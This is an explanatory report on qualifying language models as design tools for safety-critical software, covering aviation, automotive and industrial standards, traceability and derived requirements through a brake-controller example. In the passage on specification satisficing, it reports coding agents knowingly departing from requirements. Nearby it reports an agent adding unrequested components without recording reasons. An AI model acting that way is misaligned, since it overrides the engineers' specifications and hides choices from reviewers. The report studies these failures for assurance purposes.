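An annex of the IEC draft covers non-interference on a single computer, with separate headings for space, time and supporting software. Supporting software matters because an operating system often enforces the separation, and developers can rely on the partitions only if they can trust that operating system.

Two components can be free from interference and still fail together. If the clock shared by the brake channels stopped, even perfect isolation between them would not help, because neither channel would have disturbed the other. Developers have to examine such common-cause failures separately from interference.

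### Whether the standards require a human author

Some mature safety standards forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, for example, lists AI-based fault correction among its architecture techniques and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. That entry covers products that use AI to correct faults during operation, not engineers who ask a language model to design conventional software. The draft third edition mentions AI only in its scope, in references to outside guidance.

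No objective in DO-178C mentions a human author. Holloway and Graydon report that the terms of reference for the committee that wrote it called for objectives of a "technology independent nature". DO-178C also suggests activities for meeting the objectives, but an applicant may propose alternatives, subject to the authority's approval. EASA describes the guidance itself as one acceptable means of compliance among possible others.

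EASA makes the applicant responsible for carrying out the planned work and for producing the records that show the objectives have been met. The applicant is normally a company, and it remains responsible whether an employee, a subcontractor or a language model drafted the architecture.

The rules on competence also concern people. ISO 26262-2 requires an organisation to ensure that those who carry out safety work have skills that match their responsibilities, and IEC 61508-1 has a similar rule. IEC 62304 relies on the manufacturer's quality management system to cover competence. The rail standard comes closest to requiring a human author, because it defines a designer's role with its own duties and competences, and the organisation assigns a person to it. A model cannot hold that role, but the person who does could use one as a design tool, within the rules on tools. A strict assessor might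 object that someone who only accepted a finished design did not do the designer's job, and the standard does not clearly resolve that objection.

A project's own requirements can also call for human authors. Dmitriev and colleagues built a system that recognises airport signs with two different neural networks, so the AI is part of the product. Their requirements state that different individuals must implement the two networks, to reduce the chance of the same human error in both. If a team used one language model to design both channels of a similar system, naming two engineers as the designers would meet the wording of such a requirement without serving its purpose, because the model could make the same error in both channels.

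The better argument against AI authorship is that the objectives presuppose a designer who understands the design. DO-178C seldom gives the reasons behind its objectives. Holloway and Graydon found that the committee broadly agreed that nearly all of them were needed, but agreed much less on why, or on why each applied at a particular level. They write that the reasoning connecting evidence to safety exists "implicitly in the collective minds of the developers". Deviations from the design standards also need a justification, and somebody has to know why they were necessary. A model's explanation may not match how the design came about, so on this view a team could complete every required document for a generated architecture without anyone having the understanding those documents are supposed to reflect.

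Existing practice weakens this argument somewhat. EASA allows an applicant to reuse unmodified software on the basis of its original approval, provided that its level is sufficient and the applicant has resolved any safety problems from earlier use. Its designers may have left the company long ago. However, reused software has a previous approval and a service history, which a newly generated design lacks. Until it has both, the applicant needs at least one engineer who has studied the architecture closely enough to defend each decision in it, including those the model made without being asked. This condition is demanding, but an engineer can meet it without having drafted the design.

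### What the guidance leaves to judgement

Even an engineer who understands a design may find little official help in judging it. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the aviation literature gives relatively little guidance on how to architect a system for safety. The paper is about aircraft that contain AI, but this observation covers aviation practice more generally. Much of the knowledge is implicit among practitioners and standards writers. In slides for the accompanying talk, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) add that more guidance exists for software than for whole systems. They also consider a standard the wrong format for teaching material, so the gap may persist even as the standards improve.

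Aviation does have lists of design principles and architectural patterns. Airworthiness guidance contains eleven principles of fail-safe design, such as redundancy and warnings, and advises that designers may usually need to combine two or more. The original version of ARP 4754, a recommended practice for developing aircraft systems, names five architectural patterns. In one, a monitor checks a complex function and can disconnect it. In another, a backup takes over when the main function fails. Fenn and colleagues point out that the monitor pattern implies that loss of the function is the lesser concern, while the backup pattern protects against that loss.

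The monitor pattern suits the airport sign system. Its monitor suppresses the output when the two networks disagree too much, and Dmitriev and colleagues set the threshold for disagreement so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Pilots can taxi without the sign reader for a moment, so occasional gaps in its output are tolerable. The brake comparator has almost the same structure, but brakes that were unavailable even 1% of the time would be unacceptable. A reviewer would have to work out from the hazards that the pattern is wrong for the brakes, because this can't be determined from the list of patterns or the six objectives of DO-178C.

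Fenn and colleagues describe architects' practice as "hypothesise and test", in which they propose a structure based on experience, then assess whether it has the desired properties. With a language model, proposing a structure takes very little effort, so assurance depends mostly on the assessment. An experienced architect has often discarded several structures before a reviewer sees one, and can describe what was wrong with them. With a generated design, the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether the structure suits the hazard.

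Language models learn mostly from text, so they probably learn less about rules of thumb that practitioners never wrote down. Capable models may infer some of these rules from published designs and accident reports, but an assessor has no simple way to find out which rules a model has learned.

Assessors also have to rely on their own judgement. Holloway and Graydon suggest that the missing reasons in DO-178C help explain why applicants report differences between assessors. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same generated brake controller, with no clause to settle the disagreement.

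Fenn and colleagues recommend a catalogue of architectural patterns and a framework for assessing whether each suits a given system. They intended the catalogue for systems that contain untrusted technology, but it would also be useful for generated designs. An engineer could require the model to name the pattern it used. The engineer could then look up the conditions under which that pattern is safe and compare them with the hazard analysis. For the brake comparator, the entry would only need to state that disconnecting both channels is acceptable where the system can safely do without the output.

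## When the AI tool itself must be qualified

A compiler can introduce an error into a brake controller without being part of it, and so can a language model that proposes the controller's architecture. Safety standards address this risk through tool qualification, which requires developers to produce formal evidence that they can trust a tool for a stated use whenever they rely on output that nobody has fully checked. If engineers check all of the output, a faulty tool wastes their time, but its errors should not reach the product.

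EASA (2026) applied this principle to AI-based tools in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities: "Tools whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification." If an organisation relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA wants each field of aviation to apply its own risk-based filter to decide which tools need qualification. Ryan (2026) also reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

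The paper explains EASA's approach and does not bind applicants. If its wording became a rule, the word "independently" would matter because DO-178C does not require an independent review of a Level B architecture. A team could then meet every DO-178C objective and still fall outside EASA's exemption.

### Classifying one generator under three standards

LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* describes two phases common to all the standards. Developers first classify the tool to establish how much confidence they need in it, and then qualify it to obtain that confidence. The details differ between standards, so the same tool can need extensive evidence in one industry and little or none in another.

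The tool to classify is the language model that designed the brake controller, together with its prompt and settings. In one version of the project, engineers fully check the architecture. In the other, they skip the search for resources that both channels share, and so accept the common clock and filter library because the model proposed them.

In aviation, DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification, and a companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify it. The classification works as follows:

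1. Establish whether the tool replaces, reduces or automates a DO-178C process without anyone verifying its output as the standard specifies. If not, the tool needs no qualification.
2. If the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error, it meets criterion 1.
3. If the tool can only fail to detect an error, establish whether the team also uses its results to justify cutting back some other process. If so, it meets criterion 2, and otherwise criterion 3.
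4. Look up the tool qualification level (TQL) for that criterion and the software's DAL.

Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools for aviation software, gives the levels in this form:

| Criterion | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: could miss an error, and the team cuts back another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
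| 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest tool qualification level, and Rapita Systems compares the rigour of testing at the stricter levels with that for Level A software. If engineers fully check the brake architecture, the classification stops at step 1. If they skip the search for shared resources and the brakes count as Level A, the generator probably meets criterion 1 and needs TQL-1.

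A developer could argue that criterion 1 does not apply because an architecture is a document, not part of the airborne software. Rapita Systems places a tool under criterion 1 if it converts an architectural description into package or class structures, and a language model that only writes the description is one step further from the code. This argument is weak, because programmers will build whatever structure the description contains, including its errors.

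DO-178C also leaves a gap at Level D, where only one of the six architecture objectives, partitioning integrity, applies. On a literal reading, a team could verify the partitioning, accept the rest of a generated architecture unread, and still complete all the architecture verification that DO-178C specifies, so the tool would not need qualification. EASA's condition that someone verify the output "fully" would close this gap.

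In the car industry, developers classify tools under Part 8 of ISO 26262:

1. Determine the tool impact (TI). It is TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could do neither.
2. Determine the tool error detection (TD), which is the confidence that the developers would prevent or detect such a malfunction. High confidence gives TD1, medium confidence TD2, and anything less TD3.
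3. Combine the two into a tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always gives TCL1. With TI2, the result is TCL1 for TD1, TCL2 for TD2 and TCL3 for TD3.

A higher TCL means that the developers need more confidence in the tool, and TCL1 requires no qualification. The brake generator has impact TI2, because an error in the architecture can end up in the brakes. A full check, including the search for shared resources, can justify TD1 and therefore TCL1. Without that search, the classification depends on the team's later tests. If the team plans a test that stops the clock, which would make both channels fail, it might claim TD2, because its tests would reveal some shared resources but not all of them. With no systematic measure of this kind, the result is TD3 and TCL3.

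IEC 61508 sorts tools by what they produce. The classes in the 2010 edition work as follows:

1. If the output can contribute directly or indirectly to the executable code, the tool is in class T3.
2. If the tool supports testing or verification, so that its errors could hide a defect but not create one, it is in class T2.
3. Otherwise, it is in class T1.

*IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024) gives an optimising compiler as an example of T3 and a static analysis tool as an example of T2. Its examples of T1 include design support tools that do not generate code, which would put the brake generator in T1. By the definition, however, it should be in T3, because an architecture contributes indirectly to the code that programmers write from it. The class is the same whether or not engineers check the output.

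The two readings lead to very different requirements. A T1 tool needs no qualification, no analysis of the risk from its errors and no measures against them. EL-Sayed, who works for the certification company UL Solutions, objects that such errors can still affect safety. For a T3 tool, developers need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. An assessor who cared about the purpose of the rule would probably class a generator as T3 if its design went straight to the programmers. Rail software uses the same three classes, so the same uncertainty arises there.

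### The stricter method in the draft third edition of IEC 61508

The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 classifies tools by risk. As EL-Sayed describes it, impact class 3 covers tools that generate or transform something and can introduce errors into a safety function, and class 2 covers tools that can only fail to detect errors. Class 1 tools, whose errors have negligible impact compared with human errors, need no qualification. A developer who asks a model only for suggestions might claim class 1, but would have to show that engineers do not simply adopt the suggestions.

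The developer then rates how well the users of the tool can detect its errors. TD1 applies if they detect the errors in the tool's own input or output, TD2 if they detect them in data derived from it, and TD3 if neither applies. The result is a usage confidence grade from TUS-1 to TUS-4, and TUS-4 requires the most evidence. For tools in impact class 3, the grades are as follows:

| Impact on functional safety | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
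|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-1 |
| 2 | None | TUS-1 | TUS-2 |
| 3 | TUS-1 | TUS-2 | TUS-3 |
| 4 | TUS-1 | TUS-3 | TUS-4 |

The impact grades appear to follow the SIL. At the two highest grades, a tool needs TUS-1 even if users would detect its errors in its direct output. This departs from the principle that full checking removes the need for qualification, but TUS-1 is light. Most of its evidence is optional, and the main items are a plan for using the tool, its classification and user documentation. EL-Sayed's figures come from 2024 and IEC may have changed them since, but the 2025 committee draft contained tables with the same structure.

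The next table puts the results for the brake generator side by side, with the brakes at the strictest level in each scheme.

| Standard | Output fully checked | Search for shared resources dropped |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | No qualification | TQL-1 |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TCL1, no qualification | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | T1 or T3, depending on the reading | The same |
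| IEC 61508, draft third edition | TUS-1 | TUS-3 or TUS-4 |

Dropping a single review can therefore move a project from no qualification to the strictest kind. A team that saves a few days by skipping the search for shared resources may have to produce years' worth of evidence about the model. Having a second model do the search does not avoid the problem, because that model is also a tool that could miss an error. In aviation, the second model would meet criterion 3, or criterion 2 if the team also cut back another process because of its results.

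### What qualification would demand

Qualification begins with a statement of what the tool must do, which DO-330 calls the tool operational requirements. EL-Sayed describes validation as testing the tool against them. For a compiler, the language definition specifies what each statement means, so a tester can work out the right result in advance. For an architecture generator, a requirement might be that "the proposed design contains no single point of failure that violates a safety requirement". A tester can't derive an expected output from that requirement, because many designs could satisfy it and deciding whether one does takes a safety analysis.

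Validation tests must also be able to fail. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, shows a generated unit test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected value by calling the same function, so it never fails. A team that used one model to write both the architectures and the criteria for judging them would risk the same circularity.

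The usual alternative to testing is a record of successful use. The draft IEC method highly recommends a usage history at TUS-2 but only recommends it at the two stricter grades, where evidence of how the vendor specified and verified the tool becomes more important. Similarly, at ASIL D, ISO 26262 recommends validating the tool, or developing it to a safety standard, more strongly than relying on previous use or evaluating the vendor's development process.

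A convincing history would also take a long time to build. According to EL-Sayed, if software has run without failure for a time t, the confidence that its mean time to failure exceeds τ is 1 − e^(−t/τ). Showing a mean of one million hours with 95% confidence therefore takes about three million hours without a failure. The same reasoning applies to designs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one generated architecture in 1,000 contains a dangerous structural error, a team would need to check about 2,995 architectures in a row (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999)) without finding one. At two days per architecture and 220 working days a year, one engineer would need about 27 years. The test cases would also have to resemble the team's real projects, because a clean record on web shops would be little evidence that the tool can design braking systems safely.

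Version control is a further obstacle. Under IEC 61508, developers have to qualify each new version of an off-line support tool (one that runs during development, not in the product) and record which tools generated items in the configuration baseline. Providers of general models release new versions several times a year, and may change a hosted model's safeguards or supporting software between releases. The tool also includes more than the model. In the drone experiment by Marini and Krus, the prompt changed the designs so much that it needs version control as much as the model does. Seres proposes that developers also select the context for each task from the project data and verify it.

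Developers also need a list of the tool's known errors. For a compiler, an entry might state that one optimisation setting mishandles a certain type of loop, so programmers can avoid that setting. A language model's errors are harder to tie to specific conditions. When Iftikhar and Rausch reworded a task, the quality of one model's design fell sharply, and an engineer could not have predicted this from the wording. An entry such as "sometimes omits a connection" doesn't help users because it doesn't identify anything specific to avoid.

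The work of qualifying a conventional tool can also be limited. According to Rapita Systems, vendors generally qualify only some features of a verification tool and supply kits with the evidence that the tool's developer must provide. A language model has no separate feature for drawing up brake architectures that could be qualified on its own, because the same parameters produce all its answers. No provider of a general-purpose model is known to offer a DO-330 qualification kit for it.

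The usual evidence would not be very informative even with complete access to the model. At TQL-1, developers must measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the tool's code. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic, and a few prompts might exercise nearly all of it. The behaviour that matters depends on billions of learned numbers, which code coverage does not measure. A team could reach full coverage and know almost nothing about whether the model tends to give two channels the same clock.

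### The case for a frozen model with a narrow task

Seres concludes that qualifying language models under DO-330 is "currently not feasible". He would keep them unqualified, trace everything they generate and record whether a person has reviewed it. He also argues for independent models, each trained and verified for a specific use. His employer, Astra Labs, sells software of this kind, and the talk does not describe a qualified model, so the proposal is a direction for development, not evidence that the approach works.

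The argument for qualifying an AI tool is still reasonable. Several of the obstacles come from using a general model through a hosted service, and a company could remove them. It could run a model with fixed parameters on its own computers, fix the prompt and the supporting software, and always take the most probable token. The company would also have to fix the hardware, because rounding can differ between processors and occasionally change a token. The tool would then give the same output for the same input and change only when someone chose to change it. EASA's wording does not rule out qualifying such a tool, since it calls for qualification at a level that matches the risk and makes no exception for AI.

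Freezing the model makes it repeatable, but the company still has to show that its answers are right, so the task has to be narrow enough to test. Suppose the model chooses one of eight monitoring patterns based on a form with six fields, each with four possible values. The company can run all 4⁶, or 4,096, possible forms and have safety engineers check each choice. But the checked results are then a lookup table, and the company could replace the model with an ordinary program that uses the table, which would be much easier to qualify.

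A frozen model is more useful where nobody can list the inputs but an engineer can quickly judge the output. For example, it could read interface documents and flag signals with no stated unit. If checking one case takes a minute, the 2,995 cases take about 50 hours instead of 27 years. Because such a tool can miss an error but cannot insert one, in aviation it would need only TQL-5, provided the team did not use its results to cut back some other process. Qualification therefore looks most plausible for narrow tools that help an architect, and least plausible for a tool that proposes the whole structure. Training a model specially for architecture might reduce its errors, but it would not make it quicker to judge whether a design is correct.

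### The rules in December 2026

No known published safety standard contains a procedure specifically for qualifying a language model as a design tool. Several bodies are working on related rules, but most of these are still drafts or deal mainly with AI in the product.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), but the project record still lists the edition as in development, so the 2010 classes continue to apply. The new tool requirements are in Annex H, which IEC made normative in the 2025 draft, so anyone claiming conformity has to follow it. The annex has separate procedures for tools developed on demand and tools bought off the shelf. A general language model would normally belong to the second group.

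It is less clear how Annex H will apply to AI, because Part 1 also leaves most matters of AI to external guidance (IEC, 2026). A language model used in design is both an off-line support tool and an AI system. A developer could reasonably apply Annex H to it, while an assessor might want further evidence based on the external guidance.

That guidance would most naturally come from ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on functional safety and AI. *AI-based Tooling*, a slide deck from the Linux Foundation's ELISA project on using Linux in safety-related systems, lists an appendix on "AI Tool Classification and Qualification" in the draft. This appendix is the most directly relevant text in preparation, but the slides do not describe its contents. It might adapt the existing classes to AI or introduce new ones, so a company starting a project now cannot plan around it.

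ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's 2024 specification on AI, covers AI in the vehicle but excludes AI-based development tools. ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262, but until it appears, the 2018 edition applies to a language model as it does to any other tool. Its confidence levels are general enough to cover a language model, but they do not help determine how reliably engineers detect the model's errors.

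In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *AI/ML and Autonomy in Avionics* gives mid-2026 as the target publication date, and ELISA the end of 2026. The standard covers aeronautical products that implement AI, so it would not settle how to qualify a design tool even if it appeared on time.

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows AI-based tools as a separate strand of EASA's programme for 2024 to 2027, alongside rulemaking and the agency's concept paper. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA plans to add generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. A second proposal,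 planned for 2026, would add the framework to the rules for each field of aviation.

The third issue of the concept paper was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) describes its additions as reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a human user may be remote or absent. These additions concern AI in operation more than AI used in design. For now, the September paper is the clearest known statement of EASA's position on tools. An applicant who wants to use a generator without fully checking its output would have to negotiate the details with EASA.

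IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has no tool classes comparable to those in the automotive and industrial standards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued final guidance in September 2025, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software*. It covers software that manufacturers use in production or in their quality system, not software in the device. The manufacturer identifies the software's intended use, then judges whether a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. That judgment determines how much testing and documentation is appropriate.

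Design controls are part of a manufacturer's quality system, so the guidance plausibly covers an architecture generator, although FDA's examples mostly concern production and quality management. A manufacturer that relied on a generated architecture for an infusion pump without reviewing it would struggle to argue that the risk was low. The guidance gives manufacturers more freedom than DO-330 does in how they produce the evidence, but they would still have to state what the generator must do and show that it does so.

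### When an architecture counts as fully checked

Since qualifying a general model is impractical at present, a project that uses one has to rely on checking its output. For code, developers have a workable definition of a full check. They compare the code with existing low-level requirements, run tests based on those requirements, and measure which statements and decisions the tests exercised. If the tests miss some code, developers add tests or explain why that code is there. This process can still miss errors, but it is clear when the specified work is complete.

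An architecture has no equivalent measure. The requirements for the brake controller limit its response time, but they do not determine how many clocks it should have. A reviewer can trace every component to a requirement and still miss a component that should exist. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of components. A design with only 16 components has 120 pairs and 560 groups of three. Any of these groups could fail together because of a shared clock, power supply, library or mistaken assumption, and a reviewer cannot list every such cause.

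DO-178C refers to the verification that the standard itself specifies, so a Level A team could formally define "fully checked" as meeting all six architecture objectives, with independent review where the standard requires it. This definition is clear and treats a generated architecture like one drawn by an engineer. It determines whether the tool needs qualification, but meeting the objectives does not guarantee safety, and the check could still miss the model's errors.

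ISO 26262 makes the problem harder to avoid, because a tool's classification depends on how confident developers are that they would detect an error. Human architects also choose shared clocks without having to be qualified, and reviews of their designs are also incomplete, so the objection that generated designs are held to an unfair standard has some force. However, the standards require people to be competent, and reviewers have decades of experience with the mistakes people make. The published evidence on dangerous architectural errors by language models is too thin to show that the same reviews catch them equally often.

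If the brake team cannot justify high confidence, its generator falls to TCL2 and needs the qualification that a general model is unlikely to obtain. To stay at TCL1, the team has to decide, before it sees the design, which kinds of error the check must detect, and show that its methods detect them. For shared resources, the team has to trace each channel's clock, power, memory and libraries to their sources in the hardware and build files. A list of shared resources written by the model would not be enough, because the model could omit the shared clock for the same reason it gave both channels that clock.

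## Tracing design decisions and controlling changes

Engineers who check a generated architecture need to know what each part is for. They can find out through traceability, which is a set of recorded links between hazards, requirements, design elements, code and tests that can be followed in both directions. In the brake controller, one hazard is that the car does not slow when the driver presses the pedal. To address part of that hazard, a safety requirement states that the controller must detect a fault and bring the brakes into a safe condition within 50 milliseconds. The comparator is there to meet this requirement, and a module of code implements it. A test corrupts channel A's output and measures how long the controller takes to react.

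NASA's *SWE-052*, another entry in the agency's handbook, makes the project manager responsible for two-way links like these. For software in Classes A to C, the links must cover hazards, requirements, design components, code, verification and non-conformances. For Class D, NASA still requires the links to hazards and verification, but not those that run through the design and code.

### What a missing link means

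The meaning of a gap in the chain depends on the direction of tracing. In the table, for example, a model might add a network gateway to the brake controller that no requirement calls for.

| Link | Missing when followed forwards | Missing when followed backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to requirement | Nothing in the software controls the hazard | The requirement is unnecessary, or the hazard analysis overlooked something |
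| Requirement to design element | No component handles the requirement | The component is unnecessary, like the gateway, or it serves a requirement that nobody wrote down |
| Design element to code | Programmers have not built part of the design | The code does something the design does not provide for |
| Requirement to test | Nobody has shown that the software meets the requirement | The test checks behaviour that nobody asked for |

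NASA calls an element without a source an "orphan". The project team and assurance staff discuss whether the project needs it and, if so, add the missing requirement. This works well when the designer can explain what the element was for. With a generated design, a team in a hurry could write a requirement for the gateway just to close the gap. The trace would be complete, but the gateway would still have no purpose. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which hazard or user need the new requirement serves.

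According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-178C requires two-way links at Level A between system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. By the paper's definition, a set of requirements is complete when every later item has an earlier intent that explains it and every intent has later evidence that supports it. Architecture is not one of the four levels, so the links cover a structural decision, such as running both brake channels from one clock, only if someone writes it down as a requirement.

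Links also go out of date. In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) attributes this to keeping them in documents outside the code, where they degrade unnoticed as requirements, code and tests change separately. The paper proposes generating a code element for each requirement, so that changing the requirement first produces warnings and eventually stops the program from building. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), common requirements tools manage links within their own environment but do not automatically create links to individual elements of models held elsewhere. A team that keeps its requirements in one tool and a generated SysML design in another therefore still has to create those links.

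Language models can help restore missing links between architecture documents and source code. In *Who's Who?*, Fuchss, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on five software projects. The best earlier method needed a hand-drawn architecture model. Fuchss and colleagues had a language model extract component names from the documents and gave the earlier method those names instead. With GPT-4o, this approach had an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.87 using the hand-drawn models and 0.62 for the best method that used neither.

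These averages give more weight to projects with more links. When each project has equal weight, the gap widens to 0.76 against 0.82. In one small project, about half of the links that GPT-4o's version proposed were wrong, and it missed about half of the real ones. Much of the loss of precision came from GPT-4o naming one component "DataStorage" where another model had chosen "PersistenceTier". Both models also missed a cache that the documents did not describe. Newer models would probably score higher, but they also could not extract a component that the documents omit.

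A safety team could use this method to find links it may have forgotten, but a recovered link shows only that a requirement and a component appear to correspond, not that anyone designed the component to meet the requirement.

### Derived requirements

Many of the gaps in a generated design come from derived requirements, which arise from design choices rather than directly from higher-level requirements. The model that designed the brake controller had the comparator sample both channels every 10 milliseconds and report a fault after three mismatches in a row. Neither number is in the engineer's requirements. Each is reasonable in itself. Waiting for several mismatches, for example, stops a single burst of electrical noise from triggering a fault.

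The earlier timing calculation allowed 30 milliseconds for detection in the worst case and 15 for the brakes to reach a safe condition. If the supplier of the brake motors now states that reaching a safe condition takes 25 milliseconds, the total rises from 45 to 55, which exceeds the limit of 50.

Testing could easily miss this. If the fault occurs just before a comparison, the third mismatch comes after 20 milliseconds and the total is 45 milliseconds. A test that injects one fault at a random moment has about an even chance of passing.

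If the team records "report a fault after three mismatches, sampled every 10 milliseconds" as a derived requirement, they must send it to the safety engineers. AFuzion's *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, a page from an aviation training company, explains that safety staff must independently review derived requirements and that quality assurance audits this feedback. The programmer who implements the comparator may never see the motor supplier's figure, and the supplier does not know about the three mismatches. The safety engineers are responsible for the 50-millisecond limit, so they have reason to ask for both numbers and add them.

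They also have to choose a replacement, and the obvious choice is poor. Suppose noise makes the channels disagree in one comparison in 10,000, independently each time. The table shows how often noise alone would trigger a fault across a million cars, each driven for an hour a day.

| Sampling interval | Mismatches in a row | Longest total time | False alarms in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 3 (the model's choice) | 55 ms | 2 or 3 a week |
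| 10 ms | 2 | 45 ms | 3,600 a day |
| 5 ms | 3 | 40 ms | 5 a week |
| 5 ms | 4 | 45 ms | 1 in 38 years |

Waiting for only two mismatches meets the limit but causes thousands of false alarms a day, each of which could take away braking force. Sampling twice as often and waiting for four mismatches meets the limit with very few false alarms, but this assumes the comparisons are independent. A 15-millisecond burst of noise could corrupt all four samples, so someone has to measure how long the bursts last. The safety engineers therefore need the reason for the choice as well as the numbers.

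Human designers also create derived requirements and forget to record them. A model makes the problem worse because it settles many choices in one answer without distinguishing them from the engineer's own. For *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) interviewed developers who write specifications for coding agents. One described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't." Claudino and colleagues add that once the code exists, it is hard to tell which assumptions came from the developer and which from the agent.

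*Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how extensive such choices can be. Konrad and colleagues had a coding agent build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. The first asked for answers to product questions, and the agent wrote 141 lines of code in two files. The second also specified the answer format, and the agent added a validator, a retry mechanism and a fallback, for a total of 472 lines. The third gave the chatbot access to tools, and the agent wrote 827 lines and included a database. Some of this growth was necessary because the later prompts asked for more, and the paper presents the comparison as an illustration, not as proof. However, none of the prompts asked for a retry mechanism or a database, and the agent recorded no reasons for adding them.

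An agent may even depart from a requirement knowingly. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. The reason can rest on conclusions the agent drew during the task that are not in the task description. In the brake project, a model might conclude that the 50-millisecond limit applies only to detection, and then consider 30 milliseconds well within it.

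An engineer can find some of the hidden choices mechanically by comparing the numbers in the design with those in the requirements. The limits of 100 and 50 milliseconds appear in both. The 10-millisecond interval and the three mismatches appear only in the design, so each needs a parent requirement or must be recorded as a derived requirement. This comparison would miss the shared clock, which has no number associated with it. To find choices like that, the engineer has to check, for each design element, where it runs, what it shares and what happens when it stops.

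### Links and reasons

Even a complete set of links does not show that a design is right. Before the safety review, the brake team could have linked the comparator to the 50-millisecond requirement even though the comparator took up to 55 milliseconds.

Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, takes an example from the SysML v2 specification in which a formal link records that a vehicle meets its requirement to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. That would take a deceleration of about 3.9 g, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. Nothing in the model explains where the 10 metres came from, who proposed the figure or whether it was only a placeholder. When Ji questioned Claude about the requirement, Claude detected the contradiction using its general knowledge, because the engineering record contained no reasoning to retrieve. Ji concludes that this type of link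 has no place to record how or why a component meets a requirement, and that SysML v2 makes recording reasons optional.

The design rationale, meaning the reasons for a decision, including the alternatives the designer rejected, fills this gap. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) breaks the rationale for a code change into parts such as the change's goal, the need behind it, the constraints, the alternatives and the side effects. For the comparator, the side effect of faster sampling is that the program runs twice as often and uses twice the processor time.

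### Architecture decision records

Teams usually record such reasons in an architecture decision record, a short text file kept under version control with the code. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, credit Michael Nygard with introducing this lightweight form and note that its simplicity made it popular but that it is less expressive for more complex decisions. A typical record has a status, the context, the decision and its consequences. A safety-related project would at least need to add the alternatives and the assumptions.

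For the comparator, the context is the 50-millisecond limit, the 25-millisecond reaction and the noise on the signal. The decision is to sample every 5 milliseconds and report a fault after four mismatches. The rejected alternatives are in the other three rows of the table above. The main assumption is that noise bursts last less than 15 milliseconds, and the record should include the measurement that supports it.

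People often neglect these records because the architect does the writing while future maintainers get most of the benefit. About half of the open-source projects that keep them have fewer than five, according to an earlier survey cited by Gupta, Feitosa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*. Gupta and colleagues tested whether language models could write them instead. They collected over 4,500 records from 750 projects and asked four models to write each record from its title alone, or from its title and some of the project's earlier records. They then compared the results with the originals. One of their measures was BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts from 0 to 1:

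| Model | Title only | With all earlier records | With the last three records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.033 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.025 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

Earlier records helped every model, and the last three helped about as much as the whole history. Selecting the three most similar records instead of the three most recent made little difference overall. Context mattered more than model size, since the small Gemma model with three earlier records scored well above Gemini without any. The average length of Gemini's records also fell from 1,123 tokens to 680, while human-written records averaged 527. On BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of wording, the improvement was smaller, from 0.820 to 0.844 for Gemini.

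Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure similarity to what a person wrote, not whether the reasons are sound. The record's title also often states the decision, which is a further problem for safety work. Their example record is titled "Use Jest as the Testing Framework", so a model given that title only has to justify a choice somebody has already made. Given the title "Report a fault after three mismatches", a model could write a fluent record in favour of a design that misses its time limit.

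Many architects already use AI to some extent to draft decision records. In July 2026, van Heesch and colleagues led a discussion with 22 practitioners and researchers, and several participants described this as one of the most common and least controversial uses of AI. But the group agreed that people must make the decisions and answer for them. Most participants worked on web or cloud software, though six also worked on embedded systems.

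### Whether a stated reason is the real one

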